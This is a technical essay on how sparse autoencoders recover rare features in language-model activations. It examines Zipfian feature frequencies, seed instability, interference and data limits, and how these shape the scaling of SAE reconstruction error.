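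| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | One divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled each curve by the number of live latents, the three curves roughly coincided. If an SAE with $N$ live latents learns the $N$ most common features, the rarest of them has a frequency of $p_1 N^{-s}$, where $s$ is the rank exponent. A threshold proportional to $1/N$ then implies $s = 1$, which is Zipf's law. The number of live latents grows about 11-fold from the narrowest SAE to the widest, so the threshold would fall about 3-fold if $s$ were 0.5 and almost 40-fold if it were 1.5. Templeton and colleagues only speculate about the link to Zipf's law.

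By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If learning such a concept takes 1,000 examples, the SAE would also need a trillion training tokens, 25 times as many as OpenAI used for its largest SAE.

These are word frequencies, and a feature can be present without its word. The count included only names with a space on either side, so it missed names followed by a comma and included "lead" as a verb. A rough calculation suggests that latents fire more often than the words occur. If feature frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the most common feature on every token and the rarest on one in 12 million, about 17 features would be present on an average token. Templeton and colleagues report only that fewer than 300 latents were active on average. If the real number was near 300, the typical latent fired much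 more often than its concept's name occurred.

### Firing frequency against rank

A more direct way to estimate the exponent is to run an SAE over a large sample of text, record the share of tokens on which each latent fires, and sort the latents from most to least frequent. If the frequencies follow a power law, plotting them against rank on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope $-s$.

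Michaud and colleagues made such plots for a few Gemma Scope SAEs. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, they measured a slope of −0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. Over that range, firing frequency falls about 30-fold in the narrower SAE and 14-fold in the wider one, compared with 100-fold under Zipf's law.

Michaud and colleagues write that these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponded to one feature. This appears to be a mistake, because their rank exponent $s$ equals $1+\alpha$. The measured slopes give $s = 0.57$ to $0.74$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. This matters because a tail with $s$ below 1 holds much more of the total than one with $s$ of 1.5 or more.

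They also offer an estimate that they call highly speculative. Language models improve as a power of their number of parameters, and one theory is that this happens because larger models learn ever rarer units of skill or knowledge. If those units are the features, the published scaling exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 are estimates of $\alpha$, which gives $s$ between 1.07 and 1.34.

The three approaches give exponents of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, 1, and 1.1 to 1.3. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the low values, since even the ten-thousandth most frequent latent in such an SAE usually fires often enough to count accurately. The two slopes from Gemma Scope also differ. If each latent matched one feature of the same layer, a wider SAE would only add latents at the rare end, and the slope between ranks 100 and 10,000 would stay the same. The SAEs may differ in other ways, such as L0, but the change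 with width suggests that the slope partly depends on how an SAE divides up its latents.

### Why a latent's frequency is not its feature's frequency

A latent can fire when its concept is absent and stay silent when the concept is present. Anthropic's July 2024 update calls the share of firings on which the concept is present the latent's specificity, and the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires its sensitivity. The firing frequency follows from the two:

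$$\text{firing frequency} = \text{concept frequency} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

Suppose a concept is present on one token in a million, and its latent fires on 80 percent of those tokens. If only 10 percent of the latent's firings are on the concept, the latent fires on eight tokens in a million, and the plot shows the concept as eight times more common than it is. If specificity is lower for rare concepts than for common ones, the slope will be too shallow.

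The best-known latent in the Claude 3 Sonnet study has low specificity. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but Templeton and colleagues found that it also activates weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time the latent is active.

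Sensitivity is harder to measure, because someone has to find the concept's occurrences without using the latent. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 text snippets for their relevance to each of four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to give enough examples. For the other three, the latents did not perfectly match the broad concepts researchers had named them after, and there was some evidence that several latents jointly represented a topic.

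Wider SAEs also split latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their narrowest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the widest. A concept that had one common latent then appears in the plot as several rarer ones. If common concepts split most, the top of the curve drops and the slope becomes shallower, as it does between the two Gemma Scope SAEs. But not every new latent comes from splitting. Templeton and colleagues' two wider SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest.

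Michaud and colleagues list three other distortions. Absorption makes a general latent fire less often than its feature occurs. A latent for a combination of features fires only when those features occur together. An SAE may also tile a feature manifold, for instance by covering a circle with many latents that each respond to a short arc. If a circular feature is present on 1 percent of tokens and 20 latents divide the circle equally, each latent fires on only one token in 2,000.

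Large-scale tiling should produce many latents that point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues did not find this in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE where they checked, each of those neighbours was dead. Tiling therefore probably accounts for a small part of the measured tail in these SAEs.

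A more basic problem is that many latents may match no feature at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. The features' frequencies spanned more than four orders of magnitude. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all among the most frequent, even though the SAEs had as many latents as there were features. We can't use the firing frequencies of such an SAE's remaining latents to estimate the frequencies of the features it missed.

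### A cluster of ultra-rare latents

In at least one early SAE, most of the rare latents almost certainly did not represent rare features. For *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. About 60 percent of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they formed a clearly separate cluster on a histogram of firing frequency.

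The detectors of 97.5 percent of these latents had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average direction, although their dictionary directions varied widely. Detectors for different rare features would point in different directions. Because these were so similar, the latents tended to fire together, and on one input 95 percent of them fired at once. Nanda could not find a meaning for the shared detector direction, and removing the whole cluster lowered the loss recovered only from 92 to 91 percent.

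An SAE trained with a different random seed, and so different starting weights, had a cluster with nearly the same direction, so Nanda suspected that the direction reflected something real in the activations. A reader replied that the latents might just be dying. A latent that does not help reconstruction lowers the sparsity penalty by firing as seldom as possible. The best detector direction for this keeps nearly all activations below the firing threshold, so every useless latent in every run would drift towards it.

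This explains why the latents share a direction and why their firings have no evident meaning. It also fits what happened when Nanda forced the SAE to avoid the direction, because a new cluster formed around another one. Nanda found the explanation persuasive. It fits less well with how often the latents fired. According to the reply, they should become steadily rarer, but in Nanda's run they began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion tokens. This increase is hard to interpret because he was also resetting the rarest latents at intervals.

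The size of the cluster depends on the training method. The SAE that Nanda was replicating had only 7 percent ultra-rare latents and 4 percent dead ones. When he trained on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model, he got dead latents but few ultra-rare ones. A frequency plot for his first SAE would have a long tail beginning around rank 6,500, and nearly all of that tail would come from the SAE's training. His resets would also have erased any latent for a feature that occurs on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens.

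### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE's latents are the model's features, retraining the SAE from another seed should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise their similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its detector and its dictionary direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

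Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42 percent of them. SAEs for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent. The overlap fell as SAEs got wider and rose with longer training. The latents that fired least often generally appeared in no other SAE, although some unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones. Many unshared latents were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

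One explanation is that the model has many more rare features than an SAE has latents, and each run learns a different sample of them. The overlap between runs then indicates how many rare features there are, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged fish they catch again. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one. This figure and the 42 percent overlap both fit a simple model in which 38 percent of latents appear in every SAE and each remaining latent has a 7 percent chance of appearing in any other SAE. Each SAE would then draw these remaining latents, about 20,000 of them, from a pool of roughly 290,000 features.

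But in this model the share of latents unique to one SAE would approach zero as the number of SAEs grew. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the data significantly better than one that approaches zero. If the share does level off, some latents would never recur, either because the pool is far larger or because they are not features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a large pool. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another SAE. About 52 percent were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The unstable latents differed from seed to seed but spanned much the same space, so the SAEs seem to have represented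 the same region of activation space with different sets of directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed with synthetic data that this can happen even when no feature is rare. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing with another seed, because many different sets of directions describe a plane almost equally well. The shared space in GPT-2 is far larger, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the full space, so the test shows only a possible cause.

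The firing frequencies are also evidence against treating unstable latents as dark matter in Olah's sense, meaning features too rare for the SAE to find. On average, unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens, or about one in 560, and stable ones on 0.44 percent. If the SAE had merely seen some features too few times, we would expect more data to remove the instability, but the unstable share levelled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion training tokens.

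The share of unstable latents depends heavily on the type of SAE. Fewer than 1 percent of latents were unstable in ReLU SAEs, but these SAEs also explained less of the variance than TopK SAEs with a similar L0. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents account for little of the explained variance. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's loss, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the unstable latents' lower frequency.

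### SAEs on random transformers

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so any long tail in an SAE trained on it must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. They then had a language model describe a sample of latents and scored how well the descriptions predicted where those latents fired.

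In many settings, scores were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each input token's vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, so repeated tokens no longer shared a vector. Scores then fell to near chance. The regularities that made the random models' latents describable must therefore have come from the text.

Latents in random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

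A good description is thus weak evidence that a rare latent represents something the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by randomising the SAE instead. They started each dictionary direction at random and kept its cosine similarity to that starting direction at 0.8 or higher during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

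Whether latents reappear across seeds distinguishes trained from random models much better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the random model's latents could still score well for interpretability. The trained model's stable latents must therefore depend on training. But they are mostly the more common latents, so they provide little evidence about rare ones.

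Some of the measured tail comes from the text. A latent that fires on a single word is as frequent as that word, and word frequencies follow Zipf's law whether or not a model has learned anything. The SAE's training accounts for Nanda's cluster, and probably for much of the difference in slope between the two Gemma Scope SAEs. It is hardest to establish how much of the tail comes from the model. The best evidence is the concept study by Templeton and colleagues, because they chose the concepts in advance and counted them in text instead of relying on how often latents fire. In that study, wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, down to about one token in 12 million.

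Even this result does not fully settle whether a latent is missing because the SAE had too few examples of the concept or because the model never developed a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture of text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so concepts that were rare for the model were also rare for the SAEs. Training an SAE on text in which rare concepts are common would help distinguish the two explanations. This test would need a model with random weights as a control, since an SAE can learn a latent for a common word even when the model has learned nothing about it.

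## Does Zipfian data make the tail irreducible?

Estimates of the rank exponent $s$ range from about 0.6 to 1.3. For any exponent in that range, if an SAE learns features in order of frequency, its error falls towards zero as it gets wider. The error can fall extremely slowly, but a power law of frequencies does not by itself produce an error floor. If SAEs cannot learn part of the tail at any width, there must be another cause, such as the limit on active latents, the amount of training data, interference between features, or the way an SAE divides its latents among features.

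### The error from missing features

Suppose that a model has $M$ features, all perpendicular and equally strong, and that an SAE with $N$ latents reconstructs the $N$ most frequent ones perfectly. Each missing feature adds variance in proportion to its firing probability, so the FVU is the missing features' share of the total frequency:

$$\text{FVU}(N) = \frac{\sum_{i=N+1}^{M} i^{-s}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} i^{-s}}$$

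An integral approximates the sum in the numerator:

$$\sum_{i=N+1}^{M} i^{-s} \approx \int_N^M i^{-s}\,di = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N^{-(s-1)} - M^{-(s-1)}}{s-1} & s \neq 1 \\[2ex] \ln(M/N) & s = 1 \end{cases}$$

If $s$ is above 1 and the list of features is very long, the term with $M$ vanishes and the error falls as $N^{-(s-1)}$. If $s$ is 1 or less, the total frequency grows without limit as the list gets longer, so the FVU depends on how many features there are. For $s = 1$, the first $N$ terms add up to about $\ln N + 0.577$. A billion features give a total of 21.3, of which the first 16,384 supply 10.3, so an SAE of that width leaves 52 percent of the variance unexplained. The same calculation for other widths and exponents, always with a billion features, gives:

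| Width | $s = 0.74$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 95% | 52% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 84% | 32% | 0.07% |
| 16 million | 66% | 19% | 0.02% |

With $s = 1.5$, the error halves each time the width quadruples. With $s = 1$, each doubling of the width lowers the error by about 3 percentage points. The error falls most slowly in relative terms when the exponent is just above 1 and the list is unlimited. At $s = 1.07$, halving the error requires 20,000 times as many latents.

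None of these curves levels off. On logarithmic axes, an unlimited list with $s$ above 1 gives a straight line, and a finite list gives a curve that gets steeper as $N$ approaches $M$. A floor flattens the curve instead. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, with 32 active latents, gives an FVU of 51 percent at 16,000 latents and 30 percent at 16 million. Over the same range, the Zipf column falls from almost the same value to 19 percent. The similar starting values are a coincidence of choosing a billion features. If the flattening in OpenAI's fit is real, something other than a single power law of missing features must cause it.

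The cause could still be missing features, because feature frequencies need not all follow one power law. Suppose features following a power law with $s = 1.5$ account for 80 percent of the variance, and 10 billion equally rare features, perhaps for memorised passages, account for the other 20 percent. The FVU is then 20.5 percent at 16,384 latents and 20.0 percent at 16 million. Even if all 16 million latents represented the equally rare features, they would cover less than 0.2 percent of them. The FVU would therefore appear to have a floor, although unlimited width would remove it.

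### Which exponent fits the other evidence?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath apparently misread the Gemma Scope slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 as values of $\alpha$ instead of $s = 1 + \alpha$. Their reading puts $s$ at 1.5 or more, in which case missing features would cause hardly any of the error. But the measured slopes are well below 1, so missing features could cause most of it. The formula $N^{-\alpha}$ for the loss would also not apply, because $\alpha$ would be negative and the formula would predict that the loss rises with width.

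However, a slope of 0.74 is hard to reconcile with what Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their narrowest SAE had about a million latents and explained at least 65 percent of the variance. If $s$ were 0.74 and all features were equally strong, there could be at most 5 million features. Their widest SAE had 12 million live latents, which should have been enough for every feature, yet it lacked latents for about 40 percent of London's boroughs. With $s = 1$, the same calculation allows up to 2.3 billion features, enough for the long tail that Olah described. With $s = 1.5$, the calculation sets no limit, but nearly all of the unexplained variance would need another explanation.

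The calculation assumes that all features are equally strong. The error depends on how fast a feature's variance, about $p_i m_i^2$, falls with rank. If magnitude rose as $i^{0.1}$, the millionth feature would be four times as strong as the first, and a list with $s = 1.2$ would leave the same error as one with $s = 1$ and constant magnitude. If rare features are weaker than common ones, the tail holds less variance than it would with equal strengths, and a slope of 0.74 becomes more plausible.

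### Do SAEs learn the most frequent features first?

The calculation also assumes that $N$ latents capture the $N$ most frequent features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a weaker version of this. They assume that activations are sparse sums of true features, that the SAE's sparsity matches the number of features present, and that no two features always occur together. An SAE whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible then recovers every feature whose firing probability satisfies

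$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>N} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $N$ or $M$. The condition compares a single feature with the whole tail. An SAE that lacks feature $i$ has an extra error of roughly $p_i$. If that is small next to the error the tail causes anyway, the SAE can omit the feature and still be close to the best possible.

For a power law with $s$ above 1, the condition guarantees at least on the order of $N^{1-1/s}$ features. With $s = 1.5$ and a million latents, that is about 100 features, up to a constant. With $s = 1$ or less, the tail outweighs almost every individual feature until $N$ is close to $M$, so the theorem guarantees very little. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, and Peng and colleagues expect that stronger versions are possible.

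They tested the theory on two recent models that turn whole texts into vectors, training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every wider SAE, and latents that fired more often were more likely to persist. This supports the idea that wider SAEs keep the common features and add rarer ones, though vectors for whole texts may behave differently from activations for single tokens.

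Many latents in the narrower SAEs still mixed features. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers toy franchise, while the 131,072-latent SAE separated the two. An SAE can therefore learn fewer features than it has latents, so the percentages in the table are best read as the error of an ideal SAE.

### Too many weak features at once

Even unlimited width doesn't help if a token has more features than the number of latents the SAE can activate at once. If the most common of a billion features is present on one token in ten, the average token has 2 features when $s = 1$ but 84 when $s = 0.74$. About 70 of those 84 are not among the million most common features.

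An SAE with a billion latents and an L0 of 50 could reconstruct only 50 of those 84 features on a typical token. About 40 percent of the variance would remain unexplained, even though every feature had a latent. This share can't be reduced at a fixed L0 as long as each latent represents one feature, but raising L0 to about 84 would remove most of it.

Latents for combinations of features could lower the floor, but combinations of rare features are far rarer than the features themselves. If two independent features each occur on one token in a million, they occur together on one in a trillion. The sum of dozens of weak, independent features is also close to normally distributed, so an SAE of practical width would treat it much like noise. Gao and colleagues found that error on pure Gaussian noise falls very slowly with width, and a shallow tail could produce the same slow fall without any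 noise in the model.

A low L0 can also damage latents for common features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests this with 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, its latents mixed features that tend to occur together, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents. If a real model has many weak features on every token, an SAE with an L0 of a few dozen may therefore represent even the common ones wrongly, which would add to the error from the features it leaves out.

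### Interference between directions

With more features than dimensions, an SAE also has to detect each feature through interference from the others. This interference is a bigger obstacle than the number of features that can share a space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies how many dimensions $d$ a model needs to hold $M$ features when at most $k$ are present at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation can recover every feature if $d$ is on the order of $k\ln(M/k)$. A linear decoder, which reads each feature with a single dot product, needs on the order of $k^2\ln M$ dimensions to work for every possible combination of features, and Garg and colleagues prove that far fewer would not be enough.

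The square comes from the worst case. If all $k$ active features push a reading in the same direction, each may contribute only $1/k$ of the allowed error. Random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow as $k^2$. In a typical combination, the contributions have random signs and largely cancel, and their sum grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses this to show that for random directions and features with a strength of at most 1, interference stays below $\varepsilon$ for all features at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

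$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

With 50 active features, an allowed interference of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, about 8,800 dimensions are enough for a total of 16 million features, and about 10,400 are enough for a billion. Increasing the total more than 60-fold therefore requires only 19 percent more dimensions, whereas doubling the number of active features doubles the number of dimensions needed. The formula is conservative, so fewer dimensions may be enough.

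Rare features are also harder to detect because even a very small rate of false alarms can exceed the rate at which the feature occurs. Suppose a feature of strength 1 is present on one token in a billion, in an activation with 3,584 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 9B. With 50 other features of equal strength present, interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50/3584}$, or 0.12. For false alarms to be as rare as the feature, the detector's threshold must be about six standard deviations above zero, at 0.71. The feature still exceeds this threshold on 99 percent of the tokens where it is present. With 200 other features present, the threshold rises to 1.42 and the detector catches only about 4 percent of occurrences. It could still catch a rare feature that was stronger, but it would miss one that was both rare and faint.

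These limits apply to an SAE's encoder because it also reads each latent with one dot product. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function, as an encoder does, hardly changes the number of features a linear reading can separate. But Vompa notes that transformers can in principle decode step by step over several layers, so a language model might pack features more densely than an SAE encoder can read. The theory cannot establish whether trained models do this.

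### Too few examples

An SAE of any width can't learn a feature that hardly ever occurs in its training data. A feature with a firing probability of $10^{-10}$ appears about four times in 40 billion tokens, the amount that Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE. Four examples, each mixed with dozens of other features and their interference, are unlikely to determine a direction in thousands of dimensions.

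Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give a simple rule for such limits, which they apply to language models rather than SAEs. If learning something takes $\tau$ examples, training on $D$ tokens teaches everything with a frequency of at least $\tau/D$. For a power law, the rank of the last feature learned is then

$$n = \left(\frac{p_1 D}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$$

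Assume that an SAE needs 1,000 examples per feature and that the commonest feature is present on one token in ten. An SAE with as many latents as it can use, trained on 40 billion tokens, would then learn the following numbers out of a billion features:

| Rank exponent $s$ | Features with enough examples | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 840 million | 5% |
| 1 | 4 million | 26% |
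| 1.5 | 25,000 | 0.5% |

With a steep tail, the data has enough examples to learn only 25,000 features, so most of a 16-million-latent dictionary would be useless, but the missing features add little to the FVU. With a shallow tail, the data has enough examples of nearly every feature, and the SAE has too few latents instead. Limited data matters most between these cases, near Zipf's law, but more data would help even there. With $s = 1$, ten times as many tokens would allow the SAE to learn ten times as many features and reduce the unexplained variance from 26 to 15 percent.

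### Does the model learn the rare features?

The same rule applies to the language model, which has to learn a feature before an SAE can find it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues assume that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. Each is either learned or not, the frequencies with which they help prediction follow a power law, and the model learns the most useful ones first. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta learned is proportional to the model's size. The loss from the unlearned quanta is the same sum over a tail as for the SAE, so it falls as a power of model size with exponent $\alpha = s - 1$. If data is the limit instead, the exponent is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

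If features behave like quanta, the tail inside the model is finite. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, again with $s = 1$, a threshold of 1,000 examples and the most common feature on one token in ten, learns a billion features. The rarest has a probability of $10^{-10}$. An SAE trained on 40 billion tokens from the same source has enough examples for 4 million of them. The other 996 million would be dark matter in Olah's sense, because the model has them but they appear too rarely in the SAE's training data for it to learn them. A model trained on 300 billion tokens would learn 30 million features, and the same SAE would miss only 11 percent of the variance.

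A gap of this kind comes from the difference between the two training sets, and training the SAE on as much text as the model was trained on could in principle close it. The threshold of 1,000 is an assumption for both, and the two thresholds need not be equal. A language model might store a fact after a few dozen repetitions of a document, while an SAE may need many more examples to separate the fact's direction from everything else on those tokens.

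The evidence for the quantization model is strongest on toy data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with $s = 1.4$. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one fairly suddenly once the network or the training set was large enough, and the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts.

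For language, Michaud, Liu and colleagues used the Pythia models. The loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies $s = 1.083$ for the quanta. To measure $s$ separately, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that affected its parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell with a slope of 1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the slope is compatible with 1.083 but also, roughly, with Zipf's law. A sample of 10,000 tokens also contains almost no information about anything that occurs once in a million tokens.

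"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes the assumption that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, as probably its riskiest. For most tokens, the loss fell gradually over several model sizes instead of dropping at one. This could be because each prediction uses many quanta, but learning without discrete pieces would look similar.

A model may also represent rare features that it has too few dimensions to keep separate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) compares toy models with weak and strong superposition. With weak superposition, the loss is close to the total frequency of the features that a model does not represent, as in the quantization model, and it follows a power law if the frequencies do. With strong superposition, the loss approximately follows a power law whatever the frequencies are. According to *Feature Superposition in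 Neural Networks*, the proposed explanation is that the model represents all features with overlapping directions, whose average squared overlap is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Under this explanation, the loss comes from interference between features rather than from missing features.

In that case, limited capacity would not cut off the tail, and the model could have far more rare features than the quantization model allows. The survey cautions that the supporting measurements on real language models concern their output layer and token frequencies, which have an exponent near 1. They don't show what limits the intermediate layers. The amount of training data would still limit the number of rare features, because no model can learn a feature from text it has never seen.

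### When common features take most of the latents

An SAE could also miss the tail because using its latents elsewhere reduces its loss more. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath investigate this with a model adapted from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). Brill models a data set as a grid of possible inputs, where neighbours that call for the same behaviour are linked at random to form clusters. The cluster sizes follow a power law at the density of links where one cluster first spans the whole grid, with $s = 2$ if the grid has at least six dimensions. A network lowers its loss by dividing its capacity among the clusters, and refining its handling of a large cluster may lower the loss more than starting on a small one.

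Michaud, Gorton and McGrath replace the clusters with features and the capacity with latents. Since they assume perpendicular features and separate latents for each, the SAE's loss is a sum of separate terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $n_i$ is the number of latents for feature $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss on that feature when it is present. For a feature with a single direction and a fixed magnitude, the first latent does all the work. For a feature manifold, more latents may keep helping, since each can cover a smaller part of the curve or surface. The model assumes that the loss on every feature falls as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, and that $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

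In the best allocation, one extra latent must lower the loss by the same amount wherever it goes. The gain from an extra latent on feature $i$ is $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal for all features gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The last feature to get a latent has an $n_i$ of about 1. Its rank is $D(N)$, the number of features the SAE discovers.

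If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, extra latents on a common feature soon stop being worthwhile, and $\gamma$ is below 1. The sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ then keeps growing as the SAE adds features, so common features take a smaller and smaller share of the latents. The number of discovered features is proportional to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as it does without manifolds.

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum converges. The commonest features keep a fixed share of all latents however wide the SAE becomes. Since $n_i$ is proportional to $N i^{-\gamma}$, it reaches 1 at a rank of

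$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the loss falls only as $N^{-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent for discovery is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find five times as many features. The commonest feature alone takes about a third of the dictionary. An SAE with 100 million latents discovers only about 190,000 features.

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath made only the most common feature a manifold and gave every other feature one direction. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features. Balancing the gains gives about the same figure. With $\beta = 0.05$, an extra latent brings the same gain on the manifold as on a new feature when the manifold has 97 million latents and the SAE has learned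 about 2.9 million other features.

Most of the remaining loss in this example comes from the manifold, the most common feature, rather than from the tail. The manifold accounts for 38 percent of the total frequency, and 97 million latents reduce its loss only to 0.40 of the starting value, which leaves 15 percent of the total. The SAE misses nearly all rare features, but all the undiscovered features together add less than 0.05 percent. A loss that falls as $N^{-0.05}$ would also be very hard to distinguish from a floor, since halving it takes a million times as many latents. The allocation model can thus explain a flattening curve, which the power-law tail could not.

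Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 to 0.7, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath read the Gemma Scope slopes, even a moderately small $\beta$ would put SAEs in the harmful regime. The slopes actually give a negative $\alpha$, which implies a heavier tail but would rule out the harmful regime, because $\beta$ is positive. The slopes are weak evidence, though, because tiling a manifold would distort the frequencies of the latents. The values of $\alpha$ from language-model scaling, 0.07 to 0.34, leave the harmful regime possible for a $\beta$ of 0.05.

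### Manifolds that vary in strength

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath estimated $\beta$ by training SAEs on one synthetic manifold at a time. On a circle, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents, each active on a short arc. On the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, which is small enough to be harmful for nearly any positive $\alpha$.

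In these tests, every point was at the same distance from the origin, so the feature always had the same strength. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs apparently learned axes for the subspace, with one latent for each end of an axis because latents can't be negative. SAEs with ReLU and JumpReLU activations both did this. An eight-dimensional feature would then take only about 16 latents. Even if every feature were like that, an SAE with $N$ latents would discover about $N/16$ features, so the loss of efficiency would not grow with width.

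Varying strength prevents tiling, probably because a latent's detector responds to both strength and direction. It measures $r\cos\theta$, where $r$ is the strength of the feature and $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and the detector's direction. If $r$ is always 1, a threshold of 0.9 selects the points within 26 degrees of that direction. If $r$ varies from 0.5 to 2, no threshold can pick out a short arc, because an activation of strength 2 that is 60 degrees away scores 1, while one of strength 0.5 in exactly the right direction scores only 0.5.

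Michaud, Gorton and McGrath think this is probably the strongest argument against harmful scaling, because real features do seem to vary in strength. They cite earlier work that observed such variation in multidimensional features of language models. Variation in strength also follows from Olah's condition for linear representations in Anthropic's July 2024 notes, which requires every point on a manifold to lie on a ray along which the feature grows stronger or weaker.

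The result may not carry over to every manifold. Olah suspects that models embed manifolds in more complicated ways than their shape requires, so that they can tell nearby points apart. A curve could then wind through many dimensions. Two latents per dimension would add up to many latents, and using them as a set of axes would require many to be active on each token, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Zaher and colleagues built curved synthetic surfaces in 128 dimensions and found that, with 32 active latents, more width continued to help well beyond two latents for each of the surface's own 4 to 16 dimensions.

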